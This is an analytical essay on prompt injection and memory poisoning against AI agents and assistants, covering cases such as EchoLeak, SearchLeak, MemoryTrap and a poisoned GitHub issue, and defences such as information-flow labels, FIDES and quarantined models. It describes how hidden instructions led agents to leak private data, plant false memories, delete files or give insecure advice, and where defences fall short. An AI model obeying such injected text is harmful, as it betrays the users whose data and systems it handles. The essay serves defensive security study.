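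Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem on its own side and customers didn't need to do anything, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports. Microsoft also confirmed to Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that data could have been stolen. Copilot was running on GPT-4 at the time, and current models resist injection far better.

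Even so, a similar leak turned up a year later. According to The Next Web, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. This chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a microsoft.com link. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data took. That stops the particular attack, but text from strangers still reaches the model, so an attacker only needs to find another route.

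### Every check on the employee passes

Only employees could use Copilot, and EchoLeak broke none of the rules about who could do what.

| Check | Result during EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Is this person an employee with access to Copilot? | Yes |
| Did this person start the session and write the question? | Yes |
| May this person read the documents that Copilot retrieved? | Yes |
| Did the outsider try to start a session? | No |

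A stronger login would not have changed any of these answers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorized. Here, the employee had authorized an answer to a question, but nobody had authorized the image request.

One of the retrieved items was an email from outside the company. Under a low-water mark with the levels from the mailbox example, retrieving it would have lowered the session's level from 2 to 0, and a policy engine could then have refused any request to an outside address. But the engine would have had to count loading an image as an action, which is easy to overlook because the browser loads it without a tool call from the model.

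Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data from elsewhere in its input without the user's consent. He compares it to a low-privilege program that reaches protected files through a more privileged one, which is an example of Hardy's confused deputy.

SearchLeak undermines even the second row of the table. The employee clicked a link containing an instruction that told Copilot what to search for, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. The attacker had therefore written the opening request in a session that the employee started.

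### Advertisers in the assistant's memory

Marketing departments were already using links like this to influence what AI assistants remember. Many assistants save facts about their users and reuse them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

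These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says that their success varied between assistants and over time, but does not say how many memories the attempts planted. When an attempt works, the assistant treats the advertiser's sentence as the user's own preference from then on.

The attack can also come through a document instead of a button. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read, such as news articles and legal filings. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They then checked whether the assistant retrieved the memory and acted on it in a new session, without the document. They tested the stages separately and put the false memory in place for the later ones, so they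 could test retrieval and action even in models that rarely saved the memory.

The results for memories aimed at the agent's actions, when the later request concerned a related subject, include these two models:

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the false memory after reading the document | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Memory is retrieved in the later session | 96% | 94% |
| Acts on the memory once it is retrieved | 79% | 60% |

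Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly every attempt to plant a memory, but it usually acted on a planted memory that was already stored. While reading the document, it could detect an odd request in a stranger's text. In the later session, the memory was only a plausible sentence among the user's saved preferences.

Across the six models tested, the complete attack succeeded between 3 and 66 percent of the time on related requests, and at most 5 percent of the time on unrelated ones. Better instructions to the model helped unevenly. One optimized prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved these memories from 81 to 2.5 percent, but the rate rose to 37.5 percent against an attack adapted to that prompt.

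### Files that count as the owner's

Coding agents keep much of their memory in ordinary files. Claude Code, for instance, stores notes about the user and each project in files named MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco examined, the first 200 lines went directly into the system prompt.

In MemoryTrap, an attack by Cisco's researchers, a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from the internet. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package has an install script, as in the attack on Cline. The script rewrites the memory files of every project on the computer and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the model's input with each new prompt. In the demonstration, the user later asked where to keep an API key. The poisoned agent recommended putting it directly into a source file that the project would share, and gave no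 warning.

After Cisco's report, Anthropic stopped loading these memories into the system prompt, starting with version 2.1.50, but it did not accept the broader complaint. Anthropic says that it fully trusts the user of the machine, and therefore any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

Anthropic has a point, because a hostile script that runs with the user's rights can steal the API key immediately, without waiting for the agent to give bad advice. Poisoned memory adds persistence, since the attacker's notes can remain after the user deletes the project. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes how one poisoned entry can also spread to other users and to helper agents. Anthropic's fix lowers the rank of the notes, but the agent still has no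 record of who wrote them.

Settings files have the same weakness, and an attacker may be able to change them without running any code first. Claude Code's project settings are stored in an ordinary file in the repository so that teammates share them automatically. Check Point Research points out that anyone who can commit to the project can therefore edit them.

On OpenClaw, add-ons called skills can place guidance files in the agent's input before the owner's first message. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 malicious skills whose guidance presented harmful actions as routine good practice. One skill described the folders that hold a project's version history as disposable clutter. When the owner later asked for more disk space, the agent deleted those folders.

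The researchers tried two vaguely worded requests per skill on each of six models, for a total of 312 runs, and report success rates between 16.0 and 64.2 percent. (The paper's introduction mentions 78 prompts and rates of up to 89 percent, but two prompts for each of 26 skills is 52.) Successes include adding an advertisement to an answer as well as stealing credentials, so the rates don't measure serious damage. The researchers ran the requests without malicious guidance on only one model, and the result was above zero in at least one category. Still, the owner had typed every request, and an open-source scanner flagged none of the 26 skills.

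### How the label gets lost

Software that labels a session correctly can still lose the label when the agent saves a note to memory. Suppose an owner's session starts at level 2 and follows the low-water mark. The agent reads a stranger's document, and the session falls to level 0. The agent then saves a note, which should also be at level 0, but the memory file holds plain text with no field for a level. The next morning, the software loads the file as the owner's preferences, at level 2.

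Neither session has broken a rule. The note went from level 0 to level 2 between them, while it was stored on disk. Biba's guarantee that information never moves to a higher level holds only if each object has the same level when one subject writes it and when the next one reads it.

Pulipaka and colleagues write the process in two steps. If M is the stored memory, U the input to the first session and W the mechanism that decides what to save, the memory afterward is

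M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

The answer to a later input U′ is then

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)),

where R retrieves memories and G is the language model. In this scheme W produces only text. To preserve the label, it would have to produce a pair (m, ℓ), in which m is the memory and ℓ is the lowest level of anything in U or M that the writer had read. R would have to return both parts, and the new session would have to drop to ℓ on reading m.

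Memory systems rewrite what they store, so labeling the stranger's exact words isn't enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They added an attacker's instruction to a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In 14.5 to 45.7 percent of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. When they tuned the instruction to the memory system, the range rose to between 30 and 71 percent.

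The instruction also multiplied, so deleting the original poisoned entry would not have cleaned the memory. An agent that retrieves a poisoned memory and acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record is a new poisoned memory. With the tuned attacks on one system, A-MEM, 63 percent of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned entries retrieved at least one that the system had written or altered after the original.

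Memory poisoning is somewhat less effective after ordinary use. When the memory already held about fifty harmless conversations, the attack never succeeded in later sessions with the system Letta. With another system, Memora, 45 percent of runs still had at least one success.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening, summarizing and ranking memories don't reliably remove malicious instructions, and recommends attaching provenance to each entry. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, require labels to persist across sessions to protect confidentiality as well. In their example, an agent retrieves one user's private budget in one session and reveals it from memory to a different user in the next.

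Persistent labels would greatly limit a personal assistant. If it reads outside mail every day, nearly everything it saves will be at level 0. Each new session will then fall to level 0 as soon as the assistant loads its memory, so restarting will no longer restore a higher level.

A reasonable compromise is to have the owner approve any memory that comes from a session with outside text, and to keep unapproved memories out of sessions with powerful tools. An owner may miss a hidden instruction in a forty-page document, but will probably notice a one-line claim that they want all their files uploaded to an unfamiliar address. The memories planted by advertisers would be harder to catch, since an owner may see no harm in a website being a "trusted source".

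### Counting what a session combines

Two rules of thumb depend on what a session combines, regardless of who started it. On the day Aim Labs published, Willison (2025) applied his lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) to the case in a short post, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*. He advises never combining all three in one agent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

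- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the owner's files, but has no way to leak data, has all three of Meta's properties but does not meet all the conditions of the trifecta.

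Copilot had all three during EchoLeak, and removing any one would have stopped the theft.

| Property | In EchoLeak | What removing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | The outsider's email | Copilot searches only mail from trusted senders, so it can't answer questions about most customers |
| B | The employee's documents and chats | Copilot has no company data, so it loses its purpose |
| C | The automatic image request | Answers contain no images or links from outside, a small loss |

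C is clearly the best property to remove here, and Microsoft had already tried to remove it by stripping outside links and restricting images to approved domains. Someone applying Meta's rule to the design on paper could have concluded that Copilot had only A and B, and approved it. Both rules depend on a complete list of the ways data can get out, and EchoLeak used one that the designers believed they had closed.

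Meta's rule also counts properties within a single session, so memory carried between sessions can defeat it. Suppose that on Monday an agent browses the web without access to private data and saves some notes, which gives it A and C. On Tuesday, a fresh session can read the owner's mailbox and send mail but opens nothing from outside, so it seems to have only B and C. If it loads Monday's notes, a web page from Monday can influence what it sends on Tuesday. The rule would catch this if Tuesday's session counted the notes as untrustworthy input, but without a label on them the software has no basis for doing so. Willison's version applies to the agent as a whole, so it would forbid this combination, but it would also forbid most useful personal assistants.

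Closing the way out doesn't protect the answer itself. An outsider's email could still lead Copilot to give the employee a false account number for a supplier, and the employee might then send the payment. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation of this kind. Qu and colleagues define the missing property as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where J is the agent's judgement on a question q after reading the data d, and δ is any added text that should make no difference to the correct answer. No restriction on tools can guarantee this, because the judgement happens inside the model.

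Both rules also apply regardless of how sensitive the outgoing information is. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the agent has to read the customer's email, look up the internal schedule and send a reply. The session has all three properties, even though the only private information it sends is a delivery date the company is happy to share. Meta would have a person approve the message, which is sensible for a few replies a day. With hundreds, people start approving messages without reading them, as Meta warns.

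## FIDES: labels that follow the data

Meta's rule applies to a session as a whole, even if all the session sends out is a delivery date. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, is finer-grained. It labels every message, tool result and tool argument by where the information came from and who may read it, and a policy engine checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

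### Pasted text and the trusted user

FIDES assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. The attacker controls some of the data that the tools return, such as emails and web pages. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Microsoft group, keeps these assumptions. It excludes attacks by the user, hostile instructions in a tool's description, and the model's ordinary mistakes.

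By default, FIDES labels the user's message as trusted and public. Suppose an employee copies a supplier's email into the chat and types "please deal with this" above it. The email says the supplier has a new bank account and asks the company to pay the latest invoice there. If the agent had opened this email with its mail tool, FIDES would have labelled the text untrusted and blocked the planner from making the payment after reading it. But the employee pasted the email, so it is part of a trusted message and the policy engine allows the payment.

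The "public" half of the label can be wrong too. If the employee pastes in a confidential contract, FIDES treats it as something anyone may read.

FIDES builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which warns that its design fails if someone can trick users into pasting untrusted text. FIDES allows other labels for user messages, so a chat program could close much of the gap by detecting pasted text and storing it separately as untrusted and private, while keeping the typed request as trusted. People also paste their own drafts, and the agent would then need their confirmation before acting on those. That seems reasonable for long blocks of text, but this approach wouldn't catch untrusted text that the user retypes.

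### How labels combine

The integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Denning's combining operator, here called the join and written ⊔, gives T ⊔ U = U. FIDES puts trusted data at the bottom of the order, the reverse of Biba's order, so a label that rises becomes more restrictive.

A confidentiality label can simply be public or secret, but FIDES can also use the set of people who may read the data. These sets combine by intersection. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, then a summary of both has the label

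{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

Each new source can only shrink the set of permitted readers, so an agent that draws on enough documents will soon produce text that only its owner may read.

To label an email, for example, Costa and colleagues take its readers to be the sender and the recipients, although any of them may have forwarded it.

### Keeping text out of the planner's context

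The planner is the part of the agent that decides what to send to the model and what to do with the reply. Costa and colleagues start with a basic planner that gives the whole conversation one context label, c. When a message with label m arrives, c becomes c ⊔ m. Every tool call that the model proposes then gets the label c, because the planner can't tell which messages influenced the call. (Some researchers try to identify those messages and join only their labels.)

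This is Biba's low-water mark in a different notation, so label creep starts the first time the agent reads its mail.

A variable-passing planner avoids this by keeping tool results out of the conversation. It stores each result in memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0#`. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner substitutes the contents just before the call runs. The model can thus forward an email without reading it, so the decision to forward stays trusted even though the email's text is untrusted.

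An agent can do little if everything is hidden from it, so FIDES hides a value only if showing it would raise the context label. It checks each part of a result separately. In an email, the timestamp can stay visible, and the sender's address can too if the mail server has authenticated it, but the subject and body go into variables. The model can still open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but the context then takes on the label of the value inside.

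### The quarantined model

Many tasks need a model to read the hidden text, if only to summarise it. Willison proposed using two models. The privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes variables between the two. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email as one variable, has the quarantined model summarise it into another, and tells the controller to display the summary, all without reading either text.

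OpenClaw's guidance recommends that the mail reader pass a summary to the main agent. Willison rules this out because an injection can survive in a summary.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and makes the assistant worse to use. A single programming mistake that forwards raw text to the privileged model also undoes the protection. FIDES reduces this risk by labeling the quarantined model's answer with the join of the labels of everything that went into it. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore still untrusted, and if the planner opens it by mistake, the context label becomes untrusted too and the policy engine uses the new label.

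### What a yes or no can convey

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, code can verify that its answer is one of them, and the privileged model may then read it. FIDES turns this exception into part of the label. The planner specifies a type for the answer, and the software prevents the quarantined model from producing anything else. FIDES orders the types by how much information they can carry:

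yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

An answer chosen from n options conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer conveys at most one bit. Free text has no fixed limit and can contain a complete set of instructions. A policy can therefore endorse untrusted yes/no answers for some actions while refusing untrusted free text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to three agents, which handle shopping, scheduling and bug fixing. A quarantined model may pass on only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a list. For the bug-fixing agent, it reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the numbers of the files that seem responsible, and the lines to look at. The agent that writes the fix never reads the report. The quarantined model's role is roughly that of a maintainer who rewrites a stranger's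 issue in their own words. No injections succeeded in the paper's tests.

Numbers are less safe than yes/no answers, because an integer without an upper limit can encode any text as digits. The privileged model would have to decode the digits, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to guard against decoding, and they restrict product review scores to between 0 and 10.

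A type restricts the form of an answer but doesn't make it true, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from the attacks they consider. Yet a single false bit is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed. If the planner is checking whether an email contains a meeting request, a false yes puts an unwanted entry in the calendar, but if it is checking whether the supplier has confirmed the new bank account, a false yes can cost the company the full amount of the invoice. A sensible test for endorsing an answer is whether the owner would accept the consequences of either possible answer if a stranger had supplied it.

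The labels also don't record how many answers the context contains. Joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the context has the same label after twenty answers as after one, although twenty yes/no answers can select among about a million combinations (2²⁰). The attacker can't choose the questions, which limits their influence, but an agent that asks one question about each of fifty emails still gives strangers far more influence than the context's label indicates. The policy engine would need a separate counter to track this.

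Typed answers can also lose their benefit between sessions. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent receives the proposed times as choices from a list, but it copies the meeting description into the calendar from a variable it can't read. On the next run it reads the calendar as trusted data, so the stranger's free text reaches the privileged model unless the calendar stores a label with each description. FIDES's formal model labels whatever a tool writes, but most real calendars have no field for a label.

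### The check before a call

FIDES leaves harmless calls, such as reading mail, unrestricted. For all other calls, it has two basic rules, which Kolluri and colleagues call trusted action and permitted flow.

| Rule | Condition for allowing the call | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | The context in which the model chose the call is trusted, and so are any arguments that the policy says must be | Paying, deleting, changing a password |
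| Permitted flow | Every recipient is in the set of people who may read the data | Any tool that sends data out |

A tool that sends data out, such as email, needs to satisfy only one of the two conditions. In a trusted context, the owner must have wanted the message sent, so the agent may send private data to someone new. An attacker can't cause this declassification because the attacker's text has not entered the context. In an untrusted context, the agent may still send messages, but only to people who were already allowed to read their contents. A hostile email might therefore get the agent to send a colleague a silly message, but not to reveal a secret.

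For most consequential tools, including the one that sends money, the rules Costa and colleagues used in the AgentDojo evaluation checked the label of the context but not the labels of the arguments. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a bill. FIDES puts the bill in a variable, the quarantined model extracts the account number into another, and the planner passes that second variable to the payment tool. The context is still trusted, so the payment goes ahead. Anyone who could alter the bill could put their own account number on it and receive the money.

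The stricter rule in the paper's general account, which also requires trusted arguments, would prevent this. It would also block payment of legitimate bills unless the owner confirmed the account number or the agent found it in a trusted list of suppliers.

### Two tasks, step by step

A task is data-independent if the user's request alone determines which tools to call and in what order. Sending a colleague a summary of today's mail is an example, because the steps are the same whatever the mail says. A task is data-dependent if the agent has to see some of the data before it can decide what to do next.

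The mailbox task from the first section shows the benefit of variables. The inbox again holds the owner's private note, a colleague's update and a stranger's hostile request. In this simplified example, FIDES labels the text of all three as untrusted, as the AgentDojo evaluation does with email.

| Step | Basic planner's context | FIDES's context | FIDES's variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner asks for the summary | T | T | None |
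| Agent reads the mail | U | T | Three emails, each U |
| A model writes the summary | U | T | Summary, U, readable only by the owner |
| Agent mails it to the colleague | Blocked | Allowed | Planner inserts the summary into the mail |

Label creep begins at the second step under the basic planner but never occurs under FIDES. The stranger's request to forward the password resets reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The request could still spoil the summary, for example by causing the model to leave out the colleague's update.

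The colleague also receives whatever the summary says about the owner's private note. Only the owner is allowed to read all three emails, so the call fails the permitted-flow rule, but it passes the trusted-action rule, and the policy requires only one of the two. The owner asked for this, but may have forgotten that the note was there. A policy that required both rules would have blocked the call.

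Costa and colleagues illustrate a data-dependent task with a request to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The planner needs some information about the emails before it can determine whether to create an event.

| Step | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Owner makes the request | T |
| Agent reads the emails into a variable | T |
| Quarantined model answers "Is there a meeting request?" into a second variable | T |
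| Planner inspects the answer, which is yes | U, yes/no |
| Quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a third variable | U, yes/no |
| Planner calls the calendar tool with the third variable | U, yes/no: allowed if the policy endorses yes/no answers for this tool |

In this example, label creep begins at the fourth step, when the planner receives the answer. If the planner had opened the emails themselves, the label would have risen to untrusted free text, and a rule requiring a trusted context would have blocked the event.

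The context is still U with type yes/no after the task ends. Suppose the owner then asks the agent, in the same conversation, to pay for the room. A cautious policy doesn't endorse yes/no answers for payments, so it blocks the request even though it came directly from the owner. The owner would have to approve the payment or start a new session.

### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d be all the data that the tools can read or write. Each run of the agent follows some path of tool calls, and that path changes the data according to a function g. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two states agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. Explicit secrecy requires that, for the path taken from d₁,

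if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

If one repeats the same calls with different secrets, all the public data comes out the same, so none of those calls has copied a secret into a public place.

The definition holds the path fixed, so the choice of path can still leak information. Suppose the owner tells the agent to withdraw them from Friday's match if a private medical report brings bad news. The agent sends a standard withdrawal that doesn't mention the report. Repeating that call with a different report sends the same message, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But the agent would not have made the call if the news had been good, so a teammate who knows about the arrangement learns the result from the withdrawal. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described.

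A stronger property, non-interference, compares what the agent would actually do in the two cases and rules out such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public after a call that might have read a secret. An assistant that had checked its owner's diary, for example, could no longer post in the team's channel. Explicit secrecy is the usual compromise in practical systems, including web browsers.

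FIDES checks each call on its own, but Costa and colleagues say the planning loop could easily be extended to keep a record of earlier calls. A policy could then add a safety property, a rule that certain things never happen during a run, such as more than one payment per request. This would limit the harm from an implicit flow without tracking the flow. The proof treats the model as a deterministic function, and the guarantee depends on correct labels and on tools that read and write only what they declare.

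Untrusted data can also influence the agent implicitly. The context label is meant to account for this, since every call inherits it, but it misses some cases. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks a variable-passing planner to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner hides the channel names and message text, but the model can still count the variables in each list, so it picks an empty channel and adds Alice. The context label never rises, although anyone who can post could have changed the counts and therefore the choice of channel. To prevent this, the planner would have to hide each list as a whole and have the quarantined model do the counting.

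The more the plan depends on what the quarantined model reports, the more an attacker can do this way. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They attacked an agent that plans all its steps in advance and uses a separate model to look at the screen. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so they made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site, even though the attacker had not added any step to the plan.

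### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that were no longer new. For the attack tests, they used GPT-4o and the benchmark's strongest built-in injection, which assumes that the attacker knows the names of the agent's tools.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security guarantee, and FIDES's variables mainly let the agent get more done under them.

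With the checks on, AgentDojo still counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and did not count them as successes. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy engine blocked. Others only changed what the assistant said, for example by making it praise a particular destination, and FIDES doesn't try to prevent those attacks.

The perfect score is also less surprising given how the data was labelled. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but it means no attack could arrive in a field labelled trusted. A company that deploys FIDES has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

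With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. With the checks off, it was 6.3 points lower with o1. The paper reports these differences as percentages, but averaging its scores over the four simulated environments shows that they are percentage points.

| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o | o1 |
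|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under the checks, FIDES completed about 19 percent more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 37 percent more with o1. But someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with an agent that has no checks, and on that comparison FIDES with o1 loses 23 points. The variables alone account for a loss of 6.3 points with o1 and almost 24 points with GPT-4o, which often confused the variables' names or failed to use the quarantined model.

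The results also varied widely between environments. With GPT-4o, the basic planner with checks completed 73 percent of the travel tasks and FIDES completed 41 percent. Many travel tools are allowed in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so hiding the data brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. But in Slack, the basic planner completed 20 percent of the tasks and FIDES completed 48 percent.

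FIDES failed many tasks because its policy worked as intended. About 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker tries to make an agent do with an injection. Labels can't distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones unless someone has vouched for the file.

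Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. The scores therefore give no evidence about how safe it is to endorse a yes-or-no answer.

### Newer models and fewer approvals

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues reran the comparison with newer models and argued that the earlier one had been unfair to FIDES. Many real agents without labels ask a person before every consequential action, so an agent that never asks is the wrong baseline. The researchers counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone, and the approvals it needed otherwise. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies and plans around them. These are the results with GPT-5:

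| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

FIDES still leads the basic planner with labels by about 14 points when nobody is available to approve anything. The variables no longer seem to reduce task completion either, evidently because better models can work with text they are not allowed to read. With unlimited approvals, FIDES with GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks than the agent without labels.

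Most of the approvals Prudentia saves come from asking the owner to endorse data instead of individual calls. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email contains a ten-item to-do list. FIDES would open the email and then need approval for each of the ten actions, while Prudentia asks once whether the email is trustworthy and then carries them all out. This is much more pleasant for the owner, but riskier if an attacker has added an eleventh item. FIDES would ask the owner to approve that item separately, whereas Prudentia's single endorsement covers the whole email, like a maintainer's label on a GitHub issue. The evaluation can't measure this risk because it assumes that people approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones.

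Planning around the policies also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES. Prudentia also cost more to run, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic planner with labels.

These sums are trivial for a short office task, but they grow quickly when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to that setting and tested it on 60 tasks that an undefended agent had already completed. The defended agent completed a third of them on the first attempt and two thirds within five attempts. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. The researchers had also removed the data-flow policies,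 because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

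## Labels in GitHub Copilot CLI and Microsoft Agent Framework

Costa and colleagues had to label only a benchmark's data, but an agent in daily use reads from GitHub, a mail service and perhaps a dozen other sources. Someone has to label the data from each source in a format the agent's software can read. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes what Microsoft and GitHub had built for this by mid-2026.

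Their prototypes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many agents use to reach their tools. The client is the program that runs the agent loop, such as GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal. Each service it connects to has a server, which lists the available tools and carries out the calls. For example, GitHub's server can read and write issues, and Microsoft's Work IQ servers do the same for mail and Teams.

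### One call, from request to result

MCP messages can carry extra information in a field called `_meta`, and the prototypes put their labels there. Clients that don't support labels keep working as before.

Copilot CLI keeps one context label for the session. When the model proposes a tool call, the client attaches this label to the request. A policy engine compares the label with the tool's policy and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. If the call goes ahead, the server runs the tool and returns the result with its own label. The client then joins that label to the context label, as the basic planner in the FIDES paper does.

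Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building their own agents, can do more than Copilot CLI. By default, it hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model read them.

### A public issue that asks for private data

Microsoft's first example is based on an attack from May 2025. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a test user has a public repository and several private ones, and asks Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public one. One issue contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them, reading the private repositories and opening a public pull request that reveals the user's salary and their plans to move to South America. GitHub's server worked correctly throughout, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

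GitHub has since made some attacks of this kind harder. In August GitHub (2025) began blocking calls that would send detectable secrets to public repositories, although most users can override the block. It can detect passwords and access tokens, but not a salary. The lockdown mode that GitHub (2025) announced in December restricts what the agent receives from untrusted contributors to public repositories, which also keeps out their honest bug reports. Invariant Labs proposed allowing only one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also prevent an agent from copying a fix between two public projects.

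Labels allow a narrower rule. In Microsoft's version, an employee called Alex has access to a private repository, and a stranger opens an issue in a public repository to request information from the private one.

| Step | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to handle the issue | | Trusted, public |
| Agent reads the public issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
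| Agent reads the private file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Agent tries to comment on the public issue | | Policy stops the call |

The policy forbids public posts from a context that is both untrusted and private. It allows both reads, even though the stranger's text may have caused the second one, because only the comment would have exposed the data. A session that stays within public repositories never becomes private, so the agent can read strangers' issues and answer them without interruption.

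Copilot CLI makes this check only if the user starts it with an experimental setting, `FIDES_IFC`. Even then, it covers only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. A partial check can stop the attack in the example, but an attacker who can choose the tool will look for one without a policy. The protocol's maintainers point out in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a single injected instruction can make an agent with an unrestricted shell leak data. A policy on GitHub comments is little help if the agent can send the same file out with a shell command.

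### Priya's figures and Marco's question

The second example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have the figures yet, has written to Alex too. To be helpful, the agent might include the sales figures in its reply to Marco.

With permitted readers as the confidentiality label, anything the agent writes after reading both emails has the label

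{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in the set, so the agent needs approval to send him the reply. If Priya had copied Marco in, the set would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

The label applies to whatever the agent writes next, even a reply that only tells Marco to expect an answer on Monday. It also applies to a reply to Priya about her own figures, because she isn't in {Alex} either. So after two emails, every reply needs approval. The agent could avoid this by answering each email before opening the next one in a new session, or by keeping each email's text in a separate variable.

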